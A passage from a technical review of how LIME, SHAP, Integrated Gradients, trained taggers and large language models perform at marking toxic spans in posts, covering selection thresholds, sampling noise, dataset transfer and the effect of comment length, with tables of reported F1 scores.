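The scores range from 0 to 1 even though the word weights stay the same. A single F1 score for LIME therefore measures LIME combined with a selection rule, and a different rule might have reversed LIME's ranking against another method.

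The weights add up to 0.86, so "pathetic" has a rescaled weight of 0.48, just under the threshold of the rule that selects nothing. Gap filling can also make the prediction worse. With the threshold at 0.1 and n = 5, the program fills the five characters of " you " and selects "shrink you pathetic troll", which lowers F1 from 0.79 to 0.72.

### Why a threshold near zero is fragile

Some developers set the threshold close to zero. For example, a study of mixed Tamil and English comments used −0.01. They may want to keep every word that contributes anything, but LIME estimates its weights from a random sample, so even a word with no effect almost never gets a weight of exactly zero.

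The size of the error follows from the sampling scheme that Mardaoui and Garreau analysed. In a long text, half of the samples contain a given word and a third contain both of two given words, so the variance of a word's presence is 1/4 and the covariance of two words is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. The regression can learn about a word only from the part of its presence that the other words do not predict, and the variance of that part approaches 1/4 − 1/12 = 1/6. With n samples and a wide kernel, the standard error of a weight is therefore about

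σ × √(6/n),

where σ is the residual standard deviation, the typical distance between the classifier's output on a perturbed text and the surrogate model's prediction.

A residual of 0.3 is not extreme. If a classifier's outputs are all close to 0 or 1, with each equally common, a residual of this size means that the surrogate model accounts for 64 percent of the variation. With 5,000 samples, the standard error is then about 0.01. The weights of words with no effect scatter around zero with roughly this spread, and a threshold of −0.01 lies one standard error below zero, so about 84 percent of these words pass. At the default kernel width, the standard error rises to about 0.012 because LIME gives many samples less weight, and roughly 79 percent of these words pass.

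Drawing more samples makes the problem worse. With 50,000 samples, the error falls to about 0.003, the weights cluster closer to zero, and more than 99 percent of the words with no effect pass the threshold. The program is then almost certain to select nearly every word that doesn't lower the probability of the label.

The selection also changes from run to run. If each word with no effect has an 84 percent chance of passing the threshold, about 27 percent of these words get a different decision in a second run. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) list variation between runs among the method's known problems. When the threshold is near zero, even tiny variations change the predicted spans.

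A slightly positive threshold can still let noise through. At 0.01, about 16 percent of the words with no effect pass, which is five or six words in a post of 36 words, the average length in the SemEval training data. At 0.05, almost none pass, because the threshold is nearly five standard errors above zero. Developers don't need marked spans to find a threshold that removes this noise. They can run LIME several times on the same text and measure how much the weights vary. But this doesn't show which of the remaining words people would mark.

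### Thresholds tuned on marked spans

Tuned thresholds are usually well above the noise in the word weights. Ding and Jurgens (2021), in *HamiltonDinggg at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, ran LIME on 8,629 posts with marked spans and tried thresholds from 0.05 to 0.50 in steps of 0.001. The best was 0.169. Their classifier was a logistic regression, not a transformer, and they used the resulting spans as extra training data for a tagger. The spans were short, as expected from a rule that is applied to each word separately. Of 800,000 Reddit comments, half of them toxic, only 693 had spans of five or more tokens.

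Schouten and colleagues tuned thresholds for LIME on BERT, using the SemEval posts and HateXplain, a collection of posts from Twitter and Gab with marked rationales. They rescaled the weights to sum to 1 and tried thresholds from −0.05 to 0.5. When a classifier first removed the posts it classified as harmless, the best threshold was 0.264 for SemEval and 0.133 for HateXplain. Without this screening, the best threshold on both datasets was 0.5, the highest they tried. A high threshold scored better there because the tuning posts included harmless ones, on which any predicted span scores zero.

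These differences change the predicted span even in a single sentence. For the post about the pathetic troll, a threshold of 0.264 selects exactly the two marked words, 0.133 also selects "shrink", and 0.5 selects nothing. A threshold therefore suits a particular mixture of posts and the habits of the people who marked them, and there is little reason to expect it to work equally well elsewhere.

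Pluciński and Klimczak compared several selection rules on an existing BERT classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia discussions. They scored words with SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) instead of LIME. SHAP scores a word by its average effect on the output over many combinations of the other words. Like LIME, it gives each word a signed score, so researchers still have to decide which scores are high enough. They tested a threshold on individual scores and a share of the total, each with raw scores and with scores rescaled to sum to 1, and chose the settings by character F1 on validation posts with marked spans.

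The rescaled scores did better overall than the raw ones, which fits the argument about redundant insults, although Pluciński and Klimczak did not test this explanation. On the SemEval test set, the SHAP spans reached an F1 of 0.599, while a BERT model trained on marked spans to tag each word reached 0.651. A third system, which took its spans from the attention weights of an older kind of neural network, reached 0.497.

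The selection rule and the training data both contribute to the difference of about five points between SHAP and the tagger. The tagger was trained on posts similar to the test posts and marked by the same raters, while the classifier behind SHAP was trained on data from another website. Pluciński and Klimczak still describe the choice of threshold as a significant bottleneck. They found that SHAP missed many more toxic words than the tagger did, and suggest that the need for a threshold also caused it to mark some harmless ones. They add that a user may need only a few of the most toxic words as an explanation, even if character F1 penalises leaving out the rest.

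Pluciński and Klimczak call explanation methods "generally unsupervised", and Benlahbib and colleagues also call their system with LIME unsupervised. The classifier and the word weights fit that description because neither requires spans marked by people, but the complete system does not if its threshold was tuned on such spans. Benlahbib and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.13 after several experiments because it performed best, and to compare thresholds by F1 they needed to know which characters people had marked.

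How much this matters depends on the number of marked posts. Setting a single threshold should require far fewer than training a tagger, and a developer who marks a hundred posts to do it still avoids most of the work. But Ding and Jurgens tuned their threshold on 8,629 posts, the combined size of the SemEval training and trial sets. Anyone with that many marked posts can train a tagger, so the main reason for extracting spans from a classifier no longer applies. A fair comparison would report how many marked posts each method used, including for tuning.

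### Letting each text set its own length

Kamp and colleagues looked for a rule that adapts to each text without marked spans, and borrowed an idea from event detection in time series. They treat the scores as a curve along the sentence and keep a word if it is a peak (it scores higher than both its neighbours) and its score is above the text's mean. In the example sentence the mean is 0.14. "Shrink" is a peak but falls below the mean, and "troll" is above the mean but next to the higher-scoring "pathetic". The rule therefore keeps only "pathetic", for an F1 of 0.73, whereas the mean alone would have selected both marked words.

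Kamp and colleagues designed the rule to pick one word from each important region, which suits a brief explanation but works against marking whole phrases. They tested it on a transformer that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The rule raised two gradient-based methods' agreement with the other methods but had little effect on LIME's. Annotators had marked four words per example on average, and overall the rule's selections matched theirs about as well as selections made with k fixed at four. The rule may therefore be useful when that average is unknown.

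The choice of cut-off matters more than the requirement that a word be a peak. In a random sequence, one position in three is a peak, because each of three adjacent scores is equally likely to be the highest. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, compared several cut-offs on sentence pairs that averaged 24 tokens. With a cut-off so low that it excluded almost nothing, LIME had 8.3 peaks per example, about a third of the tokens. A cut-off at the mean left 5.3 words, and one at the mean of the positive scores left 3.6. They recommend the mean of the positive scores because it keeps roughly as many words as people marked. The selected words may still differ from the ones people marked, and a cut-off at the mean still selects something in nearly every text, toxic or not.

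Their 2024 paper also examines phrases, the short grammatical units into which a parser divides a sentence. A phrase counts as selected if at least one of its tokens is selected. In the example, "pathetic" alone would be enough to select "pathetic troll", for an F1 of 1, or 0.88 if the parser includes "you". Different explanation methods agreed more often on phrases than on single tokens, at 0.69 against 0.61, while the level expected by chance rose only from 0.54 to 0.57. Agreement with people stayed about the same, so the experiment gives no evidence that expanding to phrases would improve the match with marked spans.

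Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, use the classifier's output to set the rationale's length for each text. They mask the highest-scoring word, then the two highest, and so on up to a limit. Each time, they measure how far the output has moved from the output on the full text, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which quantifies the difference between two probability distributions. The rationale's length is the number of masked words that moved the output furthest. A second version uses only unbroken runs of words.

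This procedure handles redundant insults well. The output drops sharply only after the program has masked all of them, so the program selects them all if the limit allows. But if a threat depends on several words together, masking the first may already reverse the output, and the program can stop there even though people would mark the whole phrase.

Chrysostomou and Aletras tested the method on BERT and two related transformers, using LIME and five other ways of scoring words. They measured comprehensiveness, which is high if removing the rationale greatly lowers the probability of the predicted label, and sufficiency, which is high if the rationale alone nearly preserves it. The table gives their results for LIME on three of their four datasets, when the program could select words anywhere in the text. Ratios above 1 mean that choosing the length for each text did better than always using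 the limit.

| | News articles (AG) | Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | Medical abstracts (Evidence Inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average words per text | 36 | 305 | 363 |
| Limit, as share of text | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Average length chosen | 16.3% | 13.4% | 7.4% |
| Average length chosen, limit doubled | 32.8% | 25.4% | 15.3% |
| Comprehensiveness, ratio | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Sufficiency, ratio | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

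The rationales were shorter and about as comprehensive. On the fourth dataset, film-review sentences averaging 18 words, comprehensiveness fell slightly, to a ratio of 0.9, and sufficiency did not change. The gains were larger for unbroken runs of words, with comprehensiveness ratios of 1.2 on the news articles and 1.3 on the medical abstracts. When the program also chose the scoring method and the type of rationale for each text, comprehensiveness on the reading-comprehension data reached 0.69, against 0.47 for the best fixed combination.

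Comprehensiveness favours this method, because the program picks the length that changes the output most when the words are masked, and comprehensiveness measures nearly the same change. Sufficiency is a more independent test, and LIME never scored better on it with this method than with a fixed length. Chrysostomou and Aletras attribute the loss in sufficiency to the shorter rationales.

The limit also strongly affects the result. When Chrysostomou and Aletras doubled it, the average length the program chose for LIME roughly doubled too. If each text had a natural length that the search could find, a higher limit should have made much less difference. They also tried ending the search once masking more words added little, but this ended it too early on long texts. A developer who uses the method therefore still has to decide roughly how much of a text a rationale may cover.

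Chrysostomou and Aletras did not compare their rationales with words that people had marked, because they were interested in faithfulness. It is an open question whether their procedure would find toxic spans better than a tuned threshold. The procedure needs no marked spans, but it must run the classifier once more for each length it tries. Increasing the length in steps of 2 percent of the text, instead of one token at a time, cut the average search time on the reading-comprehension texts from 3.1 seconds to 0.5, with little loss of comprehensiveness.

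## How well the selected words match what people mark

Schouten and colleagues ran the fullest test of the premise that a classifier relies on the words people would mark. They trained BERT to separate toxic posts from harmless ones, using labels alone, and compared LIME with three methods that use the classifier's internal workings. Saliency measures how much the output changes when a token changes slightly. Integrated Gradients adds up such changes along a path from an empty input to the real text. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity on the text with its activity on a reference input. They did this for both SemEval and HateXplain, and tuned each method's threshold on posts from the dataset used to train the classifier.

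### Four explanation methods on one BERT classifier

The table gives the average character F1 on toxic posts when the program is given the toxic label in advance. It also includes scores for a BERT tagger trained on marked spans, a list of words that occur mostly inside marked spans, and the best of four published lists of abusive words.

| | SemEval, trained on SemEval | SemEval, trained on HateXplain | HateXplain, trained on HateXplain | HateXplain, trained on SemEval |
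|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.459 | 0.176 | 0.406 | 0.235 |
| Saliency | 0.536 | 0.332 | 0.441 | 0.390 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.576 | 0.350 | 0.540 | 0.342 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.337 | 0.175 | 0.273 | 0.272 |
| List built from marked spans | 0.598 | 0.136 | 0.647 | 0.246 |
| Best published list | 0.461 | 0.461 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| BERT tagger | 0.644 | 0.257 | 0.749 | 0.427 |

When the training and test posts came from the same dataset, Integrated Gradients beat LIME by about 12 points on SemEval and 13 on HateXplain. Both methods explained the same classifier, so a difference between classifiers cannot account for the gap. A badly chosen threshold is also an unlikely cause, because raising a threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall, and LIME was worse on both. On SemEval, LIME had a precision of 0.48 and a recall of 0.63, against 0.60 and 0.77 for Integrated Gradients. LIME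 seems to have ranked the words less well, though the experiment doesn't show whether this was due to sampling noise, the classifier's response to texts with words removed, or something else.

The results for Integrated Gradients partly support the premise. On SemEval, where the typical marked span is a single insult, recall was 0.77, so a classifier trained only on labels reacted to most of what people marked. On HateXplain, recall was only 0.57, while the tagger reached 0.80. The list built from marked spans also beat every explanation method on both datasets, so knowing which words annotators tend to mark was more useful than knowing which words influenced the classifier.

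LIME did no better than the best of four published lists, which requires no training. This comparison slightly favors the lists, because the best one was chosen using the test scores. Two of the four scored below LIME on HateXplain, and three did on SemEval.

### Harmless posts

Schouten and colleagues also ran the methods on harmless posts, where the correct prediction is to mark nothing. The average score on these posts is the share left unmarked, which was 0.3 percent for LIME on HateXplain.

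The selection rule produced this result. Schouten and colleagues had tuned the threshold only on toxic posts, nearly all of which contain something to mark. They also rescaled the weights, which removed the evidence that a post is harmless. Weights of 0.004, 0.003 and 0.001 become 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125, just as weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 do, so at least one word nearly always passes the threshold.

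Tuning the threshold on toxic and harmless posts together raised the share of unmarked harmless posts to 36.3 percent, but lowered F1 on the toxic posts from 0.406 to 0.307. On SemEval, LIME already left 52 percent of the harmless posts unmarked with the original threshold. The new threshold raised this share to 67.9 percent and also raised F1 on the toxic posts slightly, to 0.477. The stricter threshold probably helped on SemEval because its test set contains many toxic posts without a marked span.

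A better remedy is to run LIME only on posts that the classifier labels toxic. With this screening, 81.3 percent of the harmless HateXplain posts and 94.6 percent of the harmless SemEval posts stayed unmarked. These figures mainly measure the classifier, since every other method, including the word lists, scored between 81 and 85 percent on HateXplain under the same screening. The classifier also screens out some toxic posts, which lowered LIME's F1 on toxic HateXplain posts to 0.374.

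### A change of dataset

LIME transferred poorly between datasets, even though the classifier never learns the marking habits of a particular group of annotators. When the classifier and threshold came from the other dataset, LIME's F1 fell to 0.235 on HateXplain and 0.176 on SemEval. All four published lists scored higher on both datasets. On SemEval, giving an empty answer for every post would also score higher, at 0.197.

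LIME kept 58 percent of its score on HateXplain and 38 percent on SemEval. The tagger kept 57 and 40 percent, so LIME gained no visible advantage from not using marked spans in training. The gradient-based methods kept more of their scores, especially Saliency, which kept 88 and 62 percent.

Schouten and colleagues examined the errors of the strongest explanation method in each direction, which was never LIME. More than a third of these errors involved missing an explicitly toxic word. When they applied Integrated Gradients to SemEval posts with a classifier trained on HateXplain, 1,209 of the 1,710 wrong predictions contained no words at all. This would happen if the threshold were too high for the new posts, or if the classifier relied on many words rather than a few. A new kind of text therefore needs at least a new threshold, and setting one requires some marked posts.

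### LIME on simpler classifiers

Benlahbib and colleagues got a much higher score by applying LIME to a linear support vector machine, which they trained on single words and word pairs from 26,164 toxic and 143,346 harmless comments. Its character F1 on the SemEval test set was 0.592, compared with 0.589 for logistic regression and 0.678 for SpanBERT, their best tagger.

The researchers deliberately included the 2,000 test posts, labelled as toxic, in the classifier's training data so that LIME would never have to explain a wrong prediction. The classifier then labelled every test post correctly. The training data did not include the spans people had marked, but a classifier in real use would make mistakes on new posts. The researchers also don't name a separate set of posts that they used to choose the threshold. For both reasons, the score is best read as an optimistic estimate.

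Even so, the 13-point gap over LIME on BERT is large. A linear classifier suits LIME because its score is already a sum of contributions from words and word pairs. Such a classifier also behaves much like a weighted list of toxic words, and these lists do well on SemEval. SHAP on BERT reached 0.599 on the same test set, so using a transformer does not in itself prevent a good score.

### Training a tagger on LIME's spans

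Ding and Jurgens made their extra training data from Reddit comments that Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service, had rated as clearly toxic or clearly harmless. They trained their logistic regression on 800,000 of these comments and used LIME to mark spans in another 800,000. They then trained RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, to tag words using the LIME-marked comments, and trained it further on the SemEval posts that people had marked.

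Training RoBERTa on LIME's spans first slightly lowered its score, from 0.675 with the marked posts alone to 0.660, although the abstract suggests that the extra data could help. Ding and Jurgens did not use the LIME data in the version they entered in the competition. The result for a model trained only on LIME's spans is more encouraging. It scored 0.613, about six points below the model trained on people's spans, though it still needed marked posts to set the threshold.

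LIME tends to select short spans, and adding them to the training data made the tagger select shorter spans too. RoBERTa tagged an average of 1.6 tokens per post when trained on both people's spans and LIME's, compared with 2.1 when trained on people's spans alone. On the 21 test posts with marked spans of five or more words, adding the LIME data lowered F1 from 0.35 to 0.21. The model also missed more obvious insults. Of 430 marked occurrences of "stupid" and related words, it tagged 331 with the LIME data and 383 without it.

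The short spans are a simpler explanation for at least part of the loss than the one Ding and Jurgens suspect, which is that the harmless Reddit comments taught the model that words like "stupid" are often innocent. The model scored just as low, 0.660, without those comments. Learning from LIME helped slightly on posts where people had marked nothing. The model trained only on people's spans tagged "Sicilian" in a comment about the Sicilian Mafia, whereas the one that had also learned from LIME correctly tagged nothing.

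They then read 200 posts on which the LIME-trained model disagreed with the official spans. In about half, the model was counted as wrong for marking a word that they considered toxic but the annotators had left out. In 58 of these posts, the annotators had marked nothing. The model missed toxic words in 40.5 percent of the sample and marked harmless ones in 13.5 percent.

### Span detection in 2025 and 2026

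*HITSZ-HLT at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes the best system in the 2021 competition, which combined three models and scored 0.708. Developers can now also ask a large language model to list the toxic words, instead of training a tagger or explaining a classifier.

Li and colleagues compared these options on their Chinese test texts. LIME, applied to a RoBERTa classifier, had a character F1 of 0.479, and Integrated Gradients had 0.499. Qwen3-8B, an open language model, reached 0.747 when prompted for the spans, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.797. Even the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 0.682, though Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters scored only 0.487.

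LIME was also slower, taking 27 minutes to process the texts while Qwen3-8B took under 15. Li and colleagues had used Gemini to help train a classifier to concentrate its scores on toxic words. That classifier scored 0.776 and took two minutes.

LIME's recall was 0.82 and its precision 0.34, which implies that it marked about 2.4 times as many characters as people did. Integrated Gradients marked only about half as many as people. A stricter cut-off would probably have raised LIME's F1, but that F1 would have to rise by 27 points to match Qwen3-8B's.

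The advantage of language models is smaller in other languages. For *X-MuTeST*, Rehman, Kasu and colleagues (2026) collected posts in English, Hindi and Telugu in which annotators had marked the hateful words. They applied LIME to two multilingual transformers and gave the same task to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and a Mistral model. They measured F1 on words instead of characters.

| | English | Hindi | Telugu |
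|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, two classifiers | 0.39, 0.39 | 0.31, 0.31 | 0.51, 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Mistral | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

LIME's good result in Telugu deserves less weight because people marked a large share of the words. The Telugu posts average 6.5 words, and people marked an average of 3.1. If the hateful posts are of average length, marking every word would give an F1 of about 0.65, higher than any system in the table. Rehman and colleagues attribute the language models' trouble with Telugu to errors in converting the posts from Latin to Telugu script.

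A tagger trained on marked spans can still outperform large language models on English text. Atil and colleagues report an F1 of 0.70 for SpanBERT, 0.65 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4o found more of the marked words than SpanBERT did, but also marked many that people had not. Asking both large language models to reason step by step raised Claude's score to 0.56 and lowered GPT-4o's to 0.59. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Penetrating Linguistic Disguises*, note that language models often miss exact span boundaries in Chinese hate speech.

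A language model can also be trained to find the spans. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) describes a model, based on Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, that was trained on many hate speech tasks together, including toxic spans. Overall, across the tasks, it was competitive with systems built for one task each.

Newer language models have replaced most of those tested and may well do better. LIME on a classifier is now rarely the best choice for someone who only wants the words people would mark. But neither a language model's answer nor a word list explains why a separate classifier flagged the post.

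### What a mismatch can mean

When LIME selects different words from the ones people mark, the explanation itself may be poor. In *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026) found a word-level F1 of about 0.2 for LIME on HateXplain and about 0.4 for Integrated Gradients. They ran LIME with only 128 perturbed texts per post. If the surrogate model's typical error is 0.3, the standard error of a word weight is then about 0.065, six times as large as with 5,000 texts. Noise of that size can easily make harmless words rank above real insults.

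However, too few samples cannot be the only explanation. On posts in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, LIME also used 128 texts but scored 0.45, compared with 0.23 for Integrated Gradients. Qureshi and colleagues also trained a separate classifier with each explanation method, rewarding it when the explanation matched people's marks. The scores therefore reflect differences between the classifiers as well as between the explanation methods.

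A method can rank words well but still match people's markings poorly if it selects too many or too few of them. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, trained BERT to direct its attention to the words people had marked in HateXplain. This model had a word-level F1 of 0.651, compared with 0.468 for LIME on an ordinary BERT classifier. The two were almost level on the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well a method ranks the marked words above the others across all possible cut-offs. The trained model scored 0.753 and LIME 0.747. Most of LIME's F1 deficit here therefore seems to come from the choice of how many words to keep.

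If the explanation and the cut-off are sound, the classifier may be using cues other than the words people marked, such as the names of social groups. One way to check is to change the classifier and keep LIME the same, as Rehman and colleagues did when they trained their two transformers to attend to the marked words. In English, LIME's F1 rose from 0.39 to 0.47 for one and 0.46 for the other, which suggests that part of the original mismatch came from what the classifiers had learned. In Hindi, the same training added less than one point. In the HateXplain comparison by Eilertsen and colleagues, a BERT classifier trained with people's marks had a slightly lower LIME score than the ordinary one, 0.452 against 0.468. Guiding a model's attention evidently does not always change which words drive its output.

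The remaining possibility is that people disagree about which words to mark. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement between annotators on the marked words, again corrected for chance, of 0.49 on HateXplain and 0.62 on a set of Portuguese comments about politicians. Annotators of the Portuguese comments agreed more closely on whether a comment was offensive (0.75), so people can agree on the label and still mark different words.

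A majority vote hides this variety. Suppose three people read "See a shrink you pathetic troll." One marks "pathetic troll", another only "pathetic" and the third only "troll". Two of the three chose each word, so the official answer contains both words but not the space between them, which only one person marked. Marking only "troll", as the third person did and a LIME rationale might, would get a character F1 of 0.56 against that answer, although the choice is reasonable.

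Such disagreement, along with oversights, affects a large share of measured errors. Schouten and colleagues read their sample of wrong predictions from word lists, taggers and explanation methods, and found the official spans doubtful in 40.9 percent of the HateXplain cases and 23.5 percent of the SemEval cases. Muscato and colleagues recommend keeping the share of annotators who chose each word instead of a yes or no. A system could then get more credit for finding a word that every annotator marked than for finding one that only some marked.

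## How text length changes the selected words

Posts in the SemEval training set average only 36 words, so finding good spans in them does not guarantee finding good spans in a long complaint or medical record. In a longer text, LIME has more words to weigh, and the part that people would mark is usually a smaller share of the text.

### LIME on short and long comments

Ravikiran and Chakravarthi (2022), in *Zero-shot Code-Mixed Offensive Span Identification through Rationale Extraction*, measured the effect of text length using 876 YouTube comments that mix Tamil and English. They trained multilingual BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa (a multilingual version of RoBERTa) to label whole comments. LIME made 5,000 copies of each test comment with words masked at random, and they kept every word with a weight of at least −0.01. They compared LIME with Integrated Gradients and averaged all scores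 over five runs.

Each classifier was trained in three ways. Plain training used existing comments labelled as offensive or not. The second scheme replaced randomly chosen words in 25,425 harmless comments with offensive ones, which produced 109,961 training comments, about two thirds of them offensive. The third scheme used these comments with three yes-or-no labels for whether an offensive word appeared at the start, in the middle or at the end.

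The table gives character F1 for LIME by comment length in characters, and the overall score for both methods.

| Training | Classifier | LIME, under 30 | LIME, 30–50 | LIME, over 50 | LIME, all | Integrated Gradients, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | BERT | 0.470 | 0.325 | 0.233 | 0.264 | 0.448 |
| Plain | RoBERTa | 0.374 | 0.328 | 0.206 | 0.243 | 0.370 |
| Plain | XLM-RoBERTa | 0.431 | 0.315 | 0.186 | 0.229 | 0.431 |
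| Inserted words | BERT | 0.485 | 0.326 | 0.213 | 0.250 | 0.448 |
| Inserted words | RoBERTa | 0.502 | 0.327 | 0.228 | 0.262 | 0.450 |
| Inserted words | XLM-RoBERTa | 0.312 | 0.276 | 0.192 | 0.219 | 0.502 |
| Position labels | BERT | 0.457 | 0.572 | 0.427 | 0.471 | 0.448 |
| Position labels | RoBERTa | 0.587 | 0.572 | 0.430 | 0.474 | 0.358 |
| Position labels | XLM-RoBERTa | 0.598 | 0.576 | 0.430 | 0.468 | 0.421 |

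With plain training, LIME's score fell by roughly half between the shortest and the longest comments for all three classifiers. The score for Integrated Gradients changed much less on the same BERT classifier, at 0.458, 0.506 and 0.425 in the three length groups.

Ravikiran and Chakravarthi suggest two causes but did not test either directly. The surrogate model may be too weak to tell the classes apart, or random masking may dilute the word weights because the masked comments look unlike the training data. The scheme with inserted words trained the classifiers on scrambled comments and did not improve LIME's results overall. This is slight evidence against the second cause, but those comments contained misplaced insults rather than mask tokens.

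Position labels nearly doubled LIME's overall score, and BERT now did best on comments of medium length. The number of masked copies and the threshold were the same as before, so the way the score changes with length must also depend on what the classifier has learned. The score still fell by about 14 points from medium to long comments for all three classifiers. It is also unclear what the weights refer to, because a classifier with three labels has three outputs. Ravikiran and Chakravarthi leave combining the explanations to future work.

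The two schemes with inserted words also depended on marked spans, because the offensive words came from a list of 2,900 that the researchers had compiled from the spans marked in the task's training comments. The improvement therefore doesn't show what LIME can extract from a classifier trained on comment labels alone.

### Errors and small groups in the results

The group of comments under 30 characters has only about 20 comments, so changing one comment's score from 0 to 1 would raise the group's average by five points. The fall from the second group to the third is better supported, because those groups have roughly 250 and 610 comments. These sizes are estimated from the overall and group scores, since an overall score is an average over all comments. BERT's plain-training scores imply that about 2 percent of the comments have under 30 characters, 28 percent have 30 to 50 and 70 percent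 have more. The same shares reproduce the other LIME totals to within a point.

BERT's scores with Integrated Gradients are identical under all three training schemes, overall and in every length group. Different training data should change a network's gradients at least slightly, and each score is an average of five runs. Perhaps the researchers applied Integrated Gradients to the same trained classifier each time, or copied one set of results into the other rows.

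With position labels, Integrated Gradients on RoBERTa scores 0.358 overall but at least 0.427 in every length group, which is impossible for an average. The group scores are identical to those of the scheme with inserted words, which copying would also explain. XLM-RoBERTa has the same problem, so the results for position labels can't be used to compare LIME and Integrated Gradients by length. The abstract also swaps the two best results, reporting 0.502 for LIME and 0.474 for Integrated Gradients.

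### Marking the whole comment

*Findings of the Shared Task on Offensive Span Identification* (Ravikiran, Chakravarthi and colleagues, 2022) describes the competition that the test comments come from. Its simplest baseline marked a random half of the characters in each comment and scored 0.398, at least 13 points higher than LIME under plain training. We can also use this result to estimate what marking every character would score.

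Let r be the share of a comment's characters that people marked. Marking a random half gives a precision of r and a recall of 1/2, so F1 is about

R = r / (r + 1/2).

Marking everything gives a precision of r and a recall of 1, so F1 is 2r/(1 + r). Writing this in terms of R instead of r gives

A = R / (1 − R/2).

For R = 0.398, A is 0.497. The marked share varies between comments, but the curve for A bends upwards, so by Jensen's inequality its average is at least its value at the average share. Marking everything would therefore score about 0.497 or more, and about 0.507 if R had a standard deviation of 0.1 across comments.

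Every overall LIME score in the study is below 0.497, including those with position labels. Only XLM-RoBERTa with Integrated Gradients and inserted words exceeds it, by half a point. A program that highlights every comment in full would be useless to a moderator, so character F1 on this dataset is weak evidence of whether a method finds the right words.

The position-label results may reflect this kind of over-marking. For comments of 30 characters or more, the three classifiers' LIME scores are within half a point of one another in each length group, although their Integrated Gradients scores differ widely. If masking words hardly changed the classifiers' outputs, all the weights would be close to zero and nearly all would be above a threshold of −0.01. LIME would then select most of each comment, whatever the classifier had learned. Counting the selected words would show whether this happened.

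Ravikiran and Chakravarthi give no baseline for each length group. The comparison needs one because a method that selects words indiscriminately also scores lower on longer texts. Marked spans in the test set average 21 characters, and the table shows what several methods would score if every comment contained one span of that length. The second row assumes that LIME gives every marked word a clearly positive weight and that every other word has a true weight of zero. Given the sampling error at the default kernel width, 79 percent of the other words would then pass a threshold of −0.01.

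| Characters in the comment | 30 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark everything | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Mark the span and 79% of the rest | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Mark a random half | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Mark half the span and nothing else | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Even with perfect underlying weights, LIME would lose more than half its F1 score between 30 and 160 characters. The loss comes entirely from precision, because longer texts contain more harmless characters to mark by mistake. The last row stays level because its method marks no harmless characters. A fall in F1 with length therefore doesn't by itself show that LIME ranks words less well in longer texts.

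### A second run of the same code

In *On the Errors in Code-Mixed Tamil-English Offensive Span Identification*, Ravikiran and Chakravarthi (2023) later reran their released code on the same 876 comments. LIME on RoBERTa, without position labels, scored 0.489 instead of 0.243. On XLM-RoBERTa it scored 0.485 instead of 0.229. They also reported results for taggers trained on marked spans, so readers can compare how much each method's score drops on longer comments.

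| | Under 30 | 30–50 | Over 50 | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, RoBERTa | 0.587 | 0.576 | 0.451 | 77% |
| LIME, XLM-RoBERTa | 0.597 | 0.584 | 0.442 | 74% |
| Integrated Gradients, XLM-RoBERTa | 0.595 | 0.570 | 0.471 | 79% |
| BERT tagger | 0.698 | 0.684 | 0.534 | 76% |
| RoBERTa tagger | 0.707 | 0.686 | 0.524 | 74% |
| XLM-RoBERTa tagger | 0.708 | 0.700 | 0.564 | 80% |

LIME kept about the same share of its score as the taggers did, even though taggers use no masking or surrogate model. This suggests that much of the remaining drop in score comes from the comments themselves. Ravikiran and Chakravarthi note that in comments under 30 characters, the offensive span often covers most of the text, which makes those comments easy for any method that marks a lot of text.

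The paper's error analysis supports this reading. For LIME on RoBERTa, 593 of the 876 predictions covered the offensive part plus extra words, and only 63 covered too little of it. For the RoBERTa tagger, the counts were 241 and 329. These counts are rough, because the error categories add up to 876 or more for every system, which would mean that no system ever matched a marked span exactly. Still, a threshold of −0.01 should make LIME select too many words.

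Reports on the two competitions suggest the opposite. Ravikiran and colleagues say that the winning system, which applied LIME to MuRIL, a transformer for Indian languages, selected too few words in longer comments. Its scores for the three length groups were 0.424, 0.371 and 0.264. All three are below its official total of 0.449, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. Weighted by the group sizes worked out above, the three scores would give a total of about 0.30.

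The second competition used 361 new comments. *Findings of the Second Shared Task on Offensive Span Identification* (Ravikiran, Ganesh and colleagues, 2023) reports that LIME on BERT scored 0.410, 0.416 and 0.225, from the shortest group of comments to the longest. Its overall score of 0.286 was again well below the 0.372 for marking a random half of the text. The score of a tagger built on an older kind of neural network fell further, from 0.380 on the shortest comments to 0.170 on the longest.

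LIME's F1 is lowest on the longest comments in every set of results. In the original study, it fell steeply as comments got longer, while the F1 of Integrated Gradients did not. But this steep fall disappeared when the same researchers reran their code.

### Why longer texts could be harder

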